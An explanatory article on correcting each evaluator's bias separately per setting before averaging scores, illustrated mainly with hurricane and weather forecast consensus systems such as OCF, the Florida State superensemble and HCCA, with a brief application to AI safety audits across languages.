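# Correcting evaluators' biases separately for each test setting before averaging their scores

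## What does it mean to correct each evaluator before averaging?

Averaging several forecasts, grades or measurements of the same thing usually gives a better number than relying on one of them. Hurricane forecasters call such an average a consensus, and *Ensemble or Consensus Models*, from Hurricanes: Science and Society, explains that it is generally more accurate than the individual computer models that go into it. Random errors partly cancel because some are too high and others too low. Habitual errors cancel less readily, because a source that always reads high raises every average that includes it. Forecasters therefore estimate how far off each source tends to be, subtract that amount, and average the corrected values.

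An evaluator is any source of scores that enters the average, and its bias can change with the test setting, in size and even in direction. Suppose three evaluators rate how reliably an AI system refuses harmful requests, from 0 to 100, once in English and once in Swahili, and the true scores are 70 in English and 50 in Swahili. Evaluator A scores the system 12 points too high in English and 6 too low in Swahili. B scores it 6 too high in both languages, and C scores it 3 too low in both.

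| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 70 | 50 |
| A reports | 82 | 44 |
| B reports | 76 | 56 |
| C reports | 67 | 47 |
| Plain average | 75 | 49 |
| Average after a single correction | 73 | 47 |
| Average after a per-setting correction | 70 | 50 |

The plain average gives everyone equal weight and corrects nothing. It comes out 5 too high in English and 1 too low in Swahili.

A single correction subtracts the same number from an evaluator's scores in every language. That number is +3 for A (the average of +12 and −6), +6 for B and −3 for C. This corrects B and C exactly but leaves A 9 too high in English and 9 too low in Swahili, so the average of the three evaluators is off by 3 in each language. In Swahili this is worse than no correction, because A's low scores had been offsetting B's high ones, and the correction removes B's excess while lowering A further.

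A per-setting correction subtracts 12 from A's scores in English and adds 6 in Swahili, which makes both averages correct. It works perfectly here because the example states the biases and contains no random error. In practice, we have to estimate the biases from data that do contain random error, which causes most of the difficulty.

### Bias, random error and notation

A score is any number an evaluator reports, such as a grade, a wind speed, or a storm's position along its track. A setting is a condition under which the evaluator reports, such as a language, a type of hazard, or a lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes).

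*Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), a standard for measurement laboratories from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines bias as the difference between the expected test result and the true value. Random error is the scatter around that expected result. A training module for weather forecasters from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR) explains the distinction with a pitcher who throws a hundred baseballs at one spot. A flaw in his throw sends them high and to the right on average, which he can learn to correct by adjusting his aim. Gusts of wind and imperfect balls add scatter that he can't correct this way.

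Halfway through, the pitcher strains his arm and starts to throw low and to the right. Someone who averaged all hundred throws would find the rightward bias, but the high and low misses would largely cancel, and the correction would leave them in place. The rightward part belongs to the pitcher in both conditions. The vertical part belongs to the pitcher in one condition, which is why a correction learned before the injury goes wrong after it. In symbols, for evaluator i in setting s:

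**xᵢₛ = Tₛ + bᵢ + dᵢₛ + eᵢₛ**

Here x is the reported score, T the true score, b the evaluator's overall bias, d its departure from b in this setting, and e the random error. Within a setting, T and e vary from case to case, but b and d are constant. An evaluator's departures average to zero across the settings. Their standard deviation, τ, is the between-setting spread, and σ is the standard deviation of the random error. Evaluator A above has b = 3 and departures of +9 and −9, so τ = 9. For B and C, τ is zero, so each needs only one correction for all settings.

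Economists use nearly the same equation. In *Microfounded Forecasting*, a study of Brazilian inflation forecasts, Gaglianone and Issler (2014) write each forecast as the sum of the best forecast possible at the time, the forecaster's bias at that horizon, and the forecaster's individual error. The gap between forecast and outcome also includes the effect of news that arrived after everyone had forecast, which is the same for all forecasters. Averaging over more forecasters shrinks the individual errors towards zero, but it does not reduce the effect of the late news, and it removes the biases only if they happen to cancel.

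Laboratory scientists have a counterpart to d as well, which ISO calls the laboratory component of bias. It is specific to a laboratory and its measuring conditions, and it can differ with the level of the quantity being measured. But ISO measures this component relative to the average of all laboratories, while b and d are relative to the truth. If every laboratory reads 5 too high, the component is zero for all of them. Averaging cannot remove this shared bias, because all the evaluators err in the same direction.

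### Calibration cases and overfitting

Any correction relies on calibration cases, which are past cases with a known true answer. An evaluator's estimated bias is its average error over those cases. A single correction pools the cases from all settings, while a per-setting correction uses only the cases from the setting being corrected.

A single correction pooled across settings depends on how many calibration cases come from each one. If A has 30 calibration cases in English and 10 in Swahili, its average error over all 40 is about +7.5, rather than the +3 it would be if both languages counted equally. Subtracting 7.5 in Swahili, where A already scores 6 too low, leaves its scores 13.5 too low.

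Splitting the calibration cases by setting can also cause overfitting, where a correction fits random errors in the calibration cases and makes scores on new cases less accurate. Suppose an evaluator has no bias and a random error of 10 points, and one setting has four calibration cases. The evaluator's average error over those four cases will typically differ from zero by about 5 points (10 divided by the square root of 4). The correction then shifts every later score in that setting by about 5 points, even though there was no bias to correct.

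A plain average adds no estimation error because it estimates no biases. With three evaluators and ten languages, a single correction per evaluator requires three estimates, while a separate correction for each language requires thirty, each from about a tenth of the data. Weather forecasters have nevertheless made separate corrections from little data. The method in *Bias-corrected short-range ensemble forecasts*, a study of the colder months of 2005/06, subtracts a separate mean bias from each model for every weather station and forecast time, using the past 12 days. Whether a setting has too little data for its own correction depends on how τ compares with the random error.

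The danger should be taken seriously. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes a long-standing "puzzle": sophisticated weighting schemes should beat the simple average but repeatedly fail to. Most explanations centre on errors in estimating the weights. A bias is simpler to estimate than a full set of weights, so the finding does not carry over directly, but errors in estimating a bias can make the average worse in the same way.

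### When correcting the average once is enough

It is natural to suppose that correcting the evaluators one by one is what buys the improvement. With equal weights and every evaluator present, it buys nothing over a cheaper procedure. Write cᵢₛ for the correction subtracted from evaluator i in setting s, and m for the number of evaluators. Then

**(1/m) Σ (xᵢₛ − cᵢₛ) = (1/m) Σ xᵢₛ − (1/m) Σ cᵢₛ**

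The left side corrects each score and then averages. The right side averages the raw scores and subtracts the mean of the biases. Gaglianone and Issler give the bias-corrected average in the right-hand form, following earlier work by Issler and Lima. In the English example, the biases are +12, +6 and −3, with a mean of 5, so the raw average of 75 becomes 70.

Finding that 5-point bias doesn't require knowing the individual biases. If all the evaluators scored the same calibration cases, the mean of their average errors is the average error of their mean. Someone who had kept only the past averages would see that they ran 5 points high in English and would arrive at the same corrected result. The random errors in the estimates are also identical, so individual correction is no noisier here, but it takes more work. With either method, the average has one bias in English and another in Swahili,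 so someone still has to decide whether to estimate them separately.

Correcting once after averaging still works when the weights are unequal but fixed. If A always counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the weighted average in English runs 6.75 too high, and subtracting 6.75 corrects it. This shortcut fails when the weights depend on the corrections. Suppose A's random error is tiny and C's is large. A looks like the worst evaluator in English on raw errors, because it is 12 points out every time, but it is the best after correction. A scheme that gives more accurate evaluators more weight therefore needs to correct first. Australia's operational consensus forecast, which Woodcock and Greenslade (2007) describe, estimates both biases and weights from the previous 30 days, then averages the bias-corrected forecasts, with more weight for those with smaller errors.

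One recent test suggests that it doesn't matter much in practice whether the correction comes before or after averaging. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *TaiJi*, trained a neural network to combine five global weather forecasts, using weights and an additive correction that both vary with place, lead time and the state of the atmosphere. Correcting each forecast before combining them gave root-mean-square errors between about 0.5% and 3% lower than correcting the combination afterwards, depending on the weather variable. Leaving out the correction altogether mattered more, raising the errors by 6% to 8%. These percentages are no guide to other problems, because the corrections in *TaiJi* are far more elaborate than a fixed bias per setting.

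The order can also matter with equal weights, if the correction changes from case to case. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) add a fraction of the previous error to the next forecast. They test this on the 1953 airline traffic figures that Bates and Granger used when they opened the field in 1969. The better of two forecasts had a mean squared error of 188, the average of the two had 150, and adding half of the average's previous error reduced it to 103. Correcting each forecaster before averaging is "not generally equivalent" to correcting the average, they note, and it leaves more quantities to estimate. The results differ when each forecaster has its own fraction, but if all of them used one half, the order would make no difference.

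A more common reason to correct evaluators individually is that some may be missing. If C's English score is missing, A and B average 79, which is 9 too high, and subtracting the panel's usual 5 still leaves the result 4 too high. If A's score is missing instead, the same subtraction makes the result 3.5 too low. Hurricane forecasters also have to deal with missing models. *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (2025) treats a consensus of four track models as valid if at least two are available. That allows eleven combinations of models, each with its own bias at every lead time. Correcting each model individually covers all eleven with four corrections per lead time.

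The last exception is a summary other than the mean, such as the median (the middle score). In English the raw scores are 82, 76 and 67, so if random errors are only a point or two, B's score will be the median nearly every time. Subtracting B's usual 6-point bias afterwards gives an unbiased result, but one that depends on B alone. Correcting first brings all three scores close to 70, so any of them could be the median, and one badly wrong score has little effect.

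Averages in log-odds, which are common when the scores are probabilities, behave differently again. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Averaging 82%, 76% and 67% on that scale and converting back gives about 75.5%, so subtracting 5 points afterwards gives 70.5%, while correcting first gives 70%. The gap grows near 0% and 100%, where a small change in probability is a larger change in log-odds. If the biases are also in log-odds, the calculation is an ordinary mean on that scale, and correcting before or after averaging gives the same result.

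### Hurricane models and safety auditors

Hurricane forecasting is the best-documented case. For each active storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts positions 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead. The evaluators are the computer models that forecasters consult, and the settings are these lead times. The models' biases change with lead time. The five models that Wang and colleagues combined all moved the storms of 2020 too slowly. Their average lagged 42 km behind at 48 hours, and the individual lags ranged from 73 to 120 km at 96 hours. A single correction for all lead times would be too large at short lead times and too small at long ones. Some systems therefore fit each lead time separately, including the one in *The Hurricane Track Fit Consensus Model for Improving Hurricane Forecasting* (2022).

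The other case, AI safety auditing, is much newer. Auditors, who are independent of a system's developer, may score the same system across languages, hazard categories and scenarios, often with few samples in each, and their biases may well vary across these settings too. The UK's AI Security Institute reports on an international exercise in which language models judged whether AI agents had behaved safely. The automated judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% of cases for one agent and 28% for another, and were more lenient than the humans in most languages. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* likewise found that people with expertise in the languages caught errors in automated results. Automated judges are only one part of an audit, but a single correction would fail if their leniency varied by language in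 this way.

The two cases differ most in whether the scores can later be checked against the truth. A five-day hurricane forecast can be checked five days later. At the end of the season, the National Hurricane Center compares its forecasts with the "best track", an analysis of each storm's path that uses all the data available afterwards. Each storm adds calibration cases at every lead time it lasted long enough to reach. No comparable event shows how safe an AI system was in Swahili, and human annotators' verdicts are also scores with their own biases. ISO allows an agreed reference value to be used when the true value is unknown. If nothing better exists, that reference can be the mean of the measurements themselves, but then a bias shared by all the evaluators does not show up.

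## How do weather forecasters correct each model at each lead time?

Large hurricane models take hours to run, so the newest finished run is usually about six hours old. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026) describes how forecasters shift that run so that its predicted position for the present matches the storm's observed position. This makes the track error zero at the start of the forecast, and any bias in how the model moves storms builds up from there.

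A model's bias doesn't always grow in proportion to lead time, so one number per model, multiplied by the lead time, isn't always enough to correct it. It would be enough for a model that moves every storm 1 km/h too slowly, which will be 12 km behind after 12 hours and 120 km behind after five days. But many Atlantic storms first drift west in the trade winds and then turn north and east into a different current of air, and a model may handle the drift well and the turn badly. *Hurricane forecasts using a suite of large-scale models* (Krishnamurti, Biswas and colleagues, 2011) shows, for example, that several forecasts put Hurricane Ivan too far to the right in 2004, most of all while it was turning over the Gulf of Mexico.

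Errors in other quantities change with lead time in different ways. If a temperature model always starts at the same hour and makes nights too warm, its bias appears only at lead times that fall at night. Waves include swell raised by earlier winds, so errors in the forecast wind take time to affect the forecast waves. Durrant, Woodcock and Greenslade, in *Consensus Forecasts of Modelled Wave Parameters*, found that errors in wind speed grew rapidly over the first 24 hours, while errors in wave height grew only slightly.

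Some of the apparent change in a model's bias across lead times comes from the sample. Forecasters can only check a five-day forecast if the storm lasted five days. For their Hurricane Frances forecasts, Krishnamurti and colleagues had 433 past cases at 12 hours and 91 at 120 hours. Long-lived storms may follow different routes from short-lived ones, so a model could show different biases at the two lead times even if its bias for each kind of storm stayed the same.

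### Subtracting the recent bias

Australia's Operational Consensus Forecasts (OCF) use the simplest of the three main designs. The Bureau of Meteorology adopted OCF as its official automated guidance in March 2005, and it covered more than 700 sites up to seven days ahead. It works site by site and day by day, using the last 30 days of forecasts and observations.

The first step is to estimate each model's bias. OCF doesn't use the ordinary mean of the 30 errors. It uses the quartiles, which are the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the sorted list:

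**cᵢₛ = (Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃) / 4**

If the quartiles of a model's errors are 1, 2 and 3 degrees too warm, the correction c is 2 degrees. Forecasters use quartiles because a single extreme error hardly moves them. If a faulty thermometer reading created one error of 30 degrees, it would shift the mean of 30 errors by a degree until that day dropped out of the window.

Next, OCF subtracts the correction and measures how large the remaining errors were over the same 30 days. Their average size, ignoring sign, is the mean absolute error (MAE). Each model gets a weight in proportion to 1/MAE, scaled so that the weights add up to one:

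**wᵢₛ = (1/MAEᵢₛ) / Σₖ (1/MAEₖₛ)**

**consensusₛ = Σᵢ wᵢₛ (xᵢₛ − cᵢₛ)**

Take three models that forecast tomorrow's maximum temperature:

| Model | Forecast | Estimated bias | Corrected | MAE after correction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 °C | +2 | 29 °C | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 27 °C | −1 | 28 °C | 2 | 0.25 |
| C | 32 °C | +1 | 31 °C | 2 | 0.25 |

The plain average is 30 °C. Correcting the biases and keeping equal weights gives 29.3 °C, and the full calculation gives 29.25 °C. So the weights make very little difference here, even though A is twice as accurate as the others.

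Durrant and colleagues show what can still go wrong by writing each forecast as truth plus bias plus random error. In the notation used earlier, the consensus becomes

**Tₛ + Σᵢ wᵢₛ (bᵢ + dᵢₛ − cᵢₛ) + Σᵢ wᵢₛ eᵢₛ**

The middle term is whatever bias the corrections missed, and the last is the averaged random error.

Woodcock and Engel (2005), in *Operational Consensus Forecasts*, report long real-time trials of operational consensus forecasts (OCF) of temperature. For the first three days, OCF's mean absolute errors were about 40% lower than those of its component forecasts. For the next day's maximum temperature, OCF's errors were 8% lower than those of the official forecasts, and it was more accurate at more than 71% of sites. For the minimum, its errors were 10% lower, and it was more accurate at more than 75% of sites. OCF's weighted average beat a simple average by about 5%.

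The 40% combines the effects of correcting and averaging. The wave study by Durrant and colleagues separates them better. They applied the OCF method to ten wave models at 14 buoys around North America and measured the root-mean-square error of 24-hour forecasts of wave height. Correcting each model's bias separately lowered the models' average error by 9%. Averaging the corrected models with equal weights brought the reduction to 34%, and weighting them by accuracy brought it to 36%. The study didn't test an average of the uncorrected models, so we can't tell how much of the 34% would have come from averaging alone. The gains changed little for forecasts up to five days ahead.

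Correction mattered far more where the biases were large. Woodcock and Greenslade (2007), in *Consensus of Numerical Model Forecasts of Significant Wave Heights*, included five shallow sites, four of them within the Great Barrier Reef, where the models were too coarse to represent the reefs. Three of the four models predicted waves about half a metre too high. Removing the biases lowered the average model's error by 45%, and OCF lowered it by 54%. But correcting the biases didn't supply the physics that the models lacked, and assuming that tomorrow's waves would match today's did slightly better than OCF, lowering the error by 57%.

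The wave study also suggests that the correction that works best for each model on its own may not be best for their average. When forecasting the period of the dominant waves, most models had biases that varied with the period. A linear correction, which adjusts for this variation, lowered individual models' error by 27% on average, compared with 18% for subtracting a constant. But after the models were averaged, the constant correction lowered error by 47%, compared with 42% for the linear one. Durrant and colleagues suggest that the errors left by the constant correction at long and short periods had opposite signs in different models and cancelled in the average.

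### Simpler and more elaborate versions

David Stensrud and Nusrat Yussouf's bias-corrected ensemble for US temperature forecasts, the 12-day method mentioned earlier, averages the corrected forecasts equally instead of weighting them by accuracy. In the summer of 2003, it used 31 model runs to forecast temperatures at more than 1,800 stations and 17 forecast times. Stensrud and Yussouf point out in *Postprocessing multimodel ensemble data for improved short-range forecasting* that this requires nearly a million corrections for every 48-hour forecast. Each correction is based on only 12 days of data.

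Each of the million estimates affects only one model run at one station and forecast time, which limits the harm from overfitting. For example, a bad estimate for Boston doesn't affect the forecast for Denver. During the day, the corrected average was more accurate than the standard US method, model output statistics (MOS), which uses regression to turn a model's output into a forecast for each station. At night, MOS was sometimes better for temperature. The comparison somewhat favours the ensemble, because it averages many runs while each MOS forecast uses one model.

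Davis and Russell's *A Multi-Model Approach to Operational NWP Bias Correction* describes how the Canadian company Pelmorex corrects each weather model separately for every run time, variable, location and lead time, using data from the past 45 days. Pelmorex makes several corrected versions of each forecast. One subtracts the average bias, another uses a linear regression, and two use a Kalman filter, which updates the estimated bias a little after each new error. The system then blends the versions, weighting each by 1/MAE⁸, where MAE is its mean absolute error.

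The eighth power makes the weights very sensitive to small differences in error. A model with a 10% larger error than its rival gets 47% of the rival's weight under the Canadian rule, compared with 91% under OCF's. Forty-five days are not really enough to measure such small differences. If daily errors are independent and normally distributed, an MAE estimated from 45 of them is typically off by about 11%, enough to change a weight by a factor of two. Even so, forecasts using the Canadian rule had errors about 20% lower for next-day temperatures than the company's existing forecasts. The existing forecasts also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that the steep weights helped.

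### Fitting all the models together

OCF weights each model separately, without accounting for errors that models share. Three of Woodcock and Greenslade's five deep-water models were Australian and nested inside one another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for the other pairs, so together they got too much weight. Averaging the three and treating the result as one model lowered the root-mean-square error from 0.42 m to 0.40 m.

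Regression can take such overlaps into account automatically, because it fits the coefficients of all the models together. The Florida State University superensemble, which first appeared in 1999, applies this to hurricanes. It predicts changes over 12 hours in latitude, longitude and wind speed, and fits each of the three separately at each lead time. The formula for the change ending at lead time j is

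**Sⱼ = Ōⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢⱼ (Fᵢⱼ − F̄ᵢⱼ)**

Ō is the average change in the past storms of the training set, F̄ is the average change that model i forecast for those storms, and F is the model's forecast for the current storm. The coefficient a sets how far a departure from the model's average forecast moves the result. The coefficients are the least-squares fit to the past storms.

The formula already corrects for bias, since F̄ − Ō is the model's average error. When the coefficients add up to one, the formula equals a weighted average of bias-corrected forecasts, as in OCF. But regression doesn't require the coefficients to add up to one or to be positive.

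Krishnamurti and colleagues work through a forecast of how far west Hurricane Ivan would move between hours 60 and 72. Past storms had moved an average of 0.44 degrees over that interval.

| Model | Forecast | Usual forecast | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.38 | +0.72 | 0.45 | +0.324 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.07 | +0.015 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.55 | +0.45 | 0.08 | +0.036 |
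| 4 | 1.20 | 0.41 | +0.79 | 0.40 | +0.316 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | +0.45 | 0.26 | +0.117 |

Adding the contributions to 0.44 gives about 1.24 degrees, which is more than any of the five models forecast. A weighted average could not exceed all five, but these coefficients add up to 1.12, so the formula slightly amplifies the models' shared forecast of unusually fast motion. The system added the 1.24 degrees to its own 60-hour position and forecast that Ivan would be at 80.54°W. Ivan was actually at 80.40°W, and the plain average of the models was 79.66°W. This is one example from a strong season, and the same amplification makes a forecast worse when the models are wrong together.

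Negative coefficients are harder to interpret. In a wind-speed forecast for Hurricane Rita, one model had a coefficient of −0.43, so the more strengthening it predicted, the less the superensemble did. Krishnamurti and colleagues take negative coefficients to mean that a model's changes ran opposite to the observed ones. Multiple regression can also produce them when two inputs are nearly identical. This is a risk for the superensemble because one of its track inputs, a consensus called GUNA, is the average of four models that it also uses individually. GUNA adds almost no new information, so many different sets of coefficients would produce nearly the same forecast.

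The developers fitted each lead time separately. They trained Atlantic forecasts only on Atlantic storms because they had seen models behave differently in other oceans. But they did not divide the Atlantic into regions, because they found that the method worked best on the whole basin.

### The Hurricane Center's own version

The National Hurricane Center introduced the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), named after the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program, in 2015. In *A Description of the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP) Corrected Consensus Approach*, Penny, Simon and colleagues (2018) call the method similar to the Florida State superensemble, with inputs and a real-time set-up designed for the center's needs. Like the superensemble, it learns unequal coefficients from past forecasts.

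HCCA has eleven inputs on the center's 2026 list, including American, British and European global models, averages of the American and European ensembles, and several specialised hurricane models. Two of the eleven are statistical models that predict only intensity, so at most nine inputs can contribute to the track forecast.

HCCA handles track and intensity separately, and the evidence supports this because different models mattered most for each. Simon, Penny and colleagues (2018), in *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)*, found that the European model and the average of the American ensemble had the largest track coefficients in 2015, in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. The European model also improved track forecasts most when they reran HCCA on the storms of 2011 to 2015. For intensity, the most important inputs were two specialised hurricane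 models. In its first season, HCCA was the most skilful model for Atlantic tracks up to 48 hours ahead.

Missing models cause more problems for a regression than for an average. OCF can work with fewer models, and tolerates the loss of up to half the observations in its window. In the regression, the coefficients depend on one another. If model 4 had been missing for Ivan, the forecast would have lost that model's contribution of 0.316, and the other coefficients would have been wrong because they were fitted with model 4 included. The Florida State team made no forecast when three or more inputs were missing, after bad experiences with only two or three.

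One alternative is to replace a missing model's position with the consensus position, as the neural network in *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* does. The Florida State formula, however, would then subtract the missing model's usual forecast from the consensus, which has a different usual value. Model 2's usual forecast was 0.62 degrees, for example, while the five models averaged 0.48. Fitting separate coefficients for every combination of available models avoids the problem, but five models already have 26 combinations of two or more.

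### A separate consensus for each forecast hour

The Hurricane Track Fit model (HFIT), a more recent relative of HCCA, fits past forecasts directly to observed storm positions. It uses a separate consensus for each forecast hour, so each input can have a different bias correction at each hour. The Florida State formula calculates the 72-hour position from the 60-hour one, so an early error carries through to later positions. HFIT avoids this by fitting each hour independently, but the corrections at neighbouring hours may not form a smooth track.

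HFIT's five inputs are the American global model, the average of that model's ensemble, the European model, a specialised hurricane model, and TVCA, the Hurricane Center's own equally weighted consensus. Because TVCA can include models that are also separate inputs, it complicates the reading of the coefficients, which *The Hurricane Track Fit Consensus Model for Improving Hurricane Forecasting* presents as interpretable measures of each model's contribution. The 2026 version of TVCA, for example, averages six models, including the European one, so with that version the European model's total influence would be its own coefficient plus a sixth of TVCA's.

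The developers tested HFIT on the Atlantic seasons of 2014 to 2021 by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data, testing it on the rest and repeating with different parts held out.

| HFIT's track errors compared with | At 24 hours | At 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| American global model | 18.5% smaller | 23% smaller |
| European model | 15.6% smaller | 15% smaller |
| Official forecast | 8.1% smaller | 7.5% smaller |

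The official forecast is the hardest of these to beat because its average error is smaller than any individual model's. But an official forecaster in 2014 didn't have data from 2021. Unless HFIT was tested on each season using only data from earlier seasons, it had an advantage that no real-time system could have.

Forecasters issue a new forecast every six hours, so successive forecasts for a storm are nearly duplicates. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the model can learn that storm's peculiarities and appear more accurate than it is. Holding out whole storms, or better still whole seasons, prevents this.

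In this test, HFIT's errors were also consistently lower than those of its inputs, including TVCA, which is a plain average. The margin over TVCA matters most for deciding whether the fitting is worth the effort, but the headline figures compare HFIT with single models and the official forecast instead.

### How much each system has to estimate

The designs differ greatly in how many numbers they estimate and how much data they use to do so. The HFIT row assumes one coefficient per input and a constant, fitted separately for latitude and longitude.

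| System | Numbers to estimate at each lead time | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Stensrud and Yussouf's ensemble | 1 bias per model run at each station | 12 days |
| OCF | 1 bias and 1 weight per model at each site | 30 days |
| Florida State superensemble, track | 7 for latitude and 7 for longitude | 433 cases at 12 hours, 91 at 120 hours (Hurricane Frances) |
| HFIT, track | 6 for latitude and 6 for longitude | Eight seasons |

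The superensemble has a coefficient for each of its six track inputs, plus one constant that absorbs all the averages in the formula. Over ten lead times, this makes 140 numbers for the track. An HCCA of the same form with nine track inputs would need 20 numbers per lead time.

The 91 cases available for estimating the seven numbers at five days contain much less information than 91 independent cases would, because four of them can come from one day of a single storm. The lead times with the largest errors also have the fewest data.

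### Short windows and long archives

A long archive reduces the random error in an estimated bias, but it also contains forecasts from models that no longer exist. Modelling centres upgrade their models often, and an upgrade can change the bias. Suppose the random error is 2 degrees, each day is independent, and an upgrade raises a model's bias by 1 degree:

| | 30-day window | 365-day window |
|---|---|---|
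| Typical random error in the estimated bias | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Error from the upgrade after 15 days | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Error from the upgrade after 30 days | 0 | 0.92 |

The long window is better while the model stays the same, but worse for most of a year after an upgrade. Woodcock and Engel therefore present OCF's ability to adapt within 30 days as one of its main features. MOS can't adapt that quickly, because its regression equations need several seasons of data from an unchanged model. Stensrud and Yussouf note in *Bias-corrected ensembles and probability forecasts* that the 12-day method can start within a few weeks of a new system's first runs.

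A simple correction needs little data. Woodcock and Greenslade tried windows of 5 to 57 events, where an event is an occasion when every forecast and the matching observation were available. With bias subtraction, forecasts stopped improving noticeably once the window reached five to nine events. Linear regression for each model needed 13, and a regression on all the models together needed 17. Stensrud and Yussouf tried windows of 2 to 25 days before choosing 12. These figures suit daily forecasts at fixed places, where the weather of the past fortnight resembles tomorrow's. They are weak evidence about settings whose cases differ more from one another.

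Other methods compromise between a short window and a long one. *Bias-corrected short-range ensemble forecasts* tests exponential smoothing, which keeps old errors but gives them less weight as they age. The Canadian scheme's two Kalman filters, which respond to new errors at different speeds, do much the same.

Hurricane forecasters can't use a 30-day window, because many months have no storms. Florida State's superensemble started each season with biases estimated from the previous season's storms, and added each new storm once it had ended. In 2004, when the models had barely changed, the superensemble had the smallest track errors at every lead time, and at five days it beat the best single model by 39 km. Three of the models changed substantially before the 2005 season, but the superensemble was still using biases from 2004. It remained best up to 48 hours, but beyond 60 hours the plain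 GUNA average did better. Krishnamurti and colleagues regard such changes as the method's main limitation. It's unclear from two seasons how much of the difference was due to the upgrades, since several storms in 2005 were also hard to forecast.

HCCA's developers also have to choose how long a training set to use. Its track forecasts seem to improve with a longer set, while its intensity forecasts depend less on the length. Keeping the set current takes regular work. A former developer's page, *HCCA*, describes updating the training data and testing new models before adding them.

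A plain average is easier to keep up to date. In the June 2026 list, TVCA includes the average of Google DeepMind's AI weather ensemble, but HCCA does not. The National Hurricane Center does not explain why. One possible reason is that a plain average can use a new model on its first day, while a fitted consensus needs a record of that model's past forecasts, from earlier seasons or from rerunning it on old storms.

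## Do corrected forecasts beat a plain average?

At the National Hurricane Center, fitted consensus models usually match or beat a plain average, but not in every season or at every lead time. The center runs both kinds and checks them against the same storms. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the errors below for Atlantic track forecasts in 2025, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). FSSE is the Florida State superensemble.

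| Lead time | HCCA (fitted) | FSSE (fitted) | TVCA (plain average) | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 20.5 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 193 |
| 24 h | 31.3 | 35.0 | 36.2 | 170 |
| 36 h | 43.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 | 155 |
| 48 h | 52.5 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 135 |
| 60 h | 66.3 | 73.2 | 76.0 | 117 |
| 72 h | 87.4 | 95.7 | 98.8 | 103 |
| 96 h | 118.4 | 145.9 | 139.6 | 78 |
| 120 h | 162.4 | 229.3 | 189.7 | 59 |

HCCA's errors were 11% to 15% smaller than those of the plain average, TVCA, at every forecast length. FSSE, the other fitted system, had errors 3% to 6% smaller than TVCA's up to 72 hours, but 5% larger at 96 hours and 21% larger at 120.

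The results for the eastern Pacific and for intensity (a storm's maximum sustained wind) are just as mixed. This table gives each fitted system's error relative to the plain average, which is TVCE for eastern Pacific tracks and IVCN for intensity. Negative numbers mean the fitted system did better.

| | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Pacific track, HCCA | −2% | −4% | −11% | −11% | −5% |
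| Eastern Pacific track, FSSE | 0% | −9% | −12% | −8% | 0% |
| Atlantic intensity, HCCA | −4% | −1% | +1% | −3% | 0% |
| Atlantic intensity, FSSE | −6% | −5% | −6% | −9% | +2% |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, HCCA | −16% | −8% | −6% | −4% | −1% |
| Eastern Pacific intensity, FSSE | −8% | −2% | −2% | +6% | +41% |

For Atlantic intensity forecasts, HCCA and the plain average had errors of 7 to 21 knots, which never differed from each other by more than 0.7 knots. FSSE was better than the plain average for forecasts up to 96 hours ahead.

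In 2025, FSSE never beat the plain average at five days, in either ocean, for track or intensity. This wasn't just one season's bad luck, because its intensity forecasts also lost skill at long lead times over the 2023–25 seasons. Noisy coefficients are a plausible cause, since a regression has the fewest past cases to learn from at five days, but HCCA has the same shortage and did much better.

HCCA's large lead on Atlantic tracks looks specific to the 2025 season. Over 2023–25, HCCA, FSSE and TVCA were the three best models, and TVCA was slightly better at the longer lead times. Since HCCA was 14% ahead at five days in 2025, it must have trailed TVCA at that lead time over the previous two seasons combined.

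### Inputs, weights and corrections all differ

Even if HCCA consistently beat TVCA, that wouldn't show that bias correction was the reason. The two average different models, and HCCA also weights its models unequally. Weights could matter a lot in a season like 2025, when the American global model's five-day Atlantic error averaged 362 nautical miles and the European model's averaged 175. Giving the European model more weight would have improved a consensus even without bias correction.

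A clean test would average the same models' forecasts in three ways: uncorrected, with each model's bias corrected, and both corrected and weighted. The wave study by Durrant and colleagues came close but left out the uncorrected average. Cangialosi and colleagues compare finished systems, which suits a forecaster choosing between them but can't isolate the effect of correction.

Successive forecasts also overlap. A storm that lasts ten days yields about 20 five-day forecasts that can be checked, so three such storms would supply the whole sample of 59. DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, treat forecasts less than 18 hours apart as correlated when they test for statistical significance. By that rule, 59 forecasts made in unbroken sequences count as roughly 20 independent ones.

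The number of independent forecasts could decide whether HCCA's five-day lead of 27 nautical miles is distinguishable from chance. Suppose the difference between HCCA's and TVCA's errors has a standard deviation of 80 nautical miles across forecasts. With 59 independent forecasts, the standard error of the average difference is about 10 nautical miles, and the lead is clear. With 20, the standard error is about 18 nautical miles, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

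The Atlantic comparison omits the first two storms of the season because one of the other models wasn't yet available. This probably made little difference to the ranking, since HCCA was again best at every lead time in a separate comparison of the main consensus models.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

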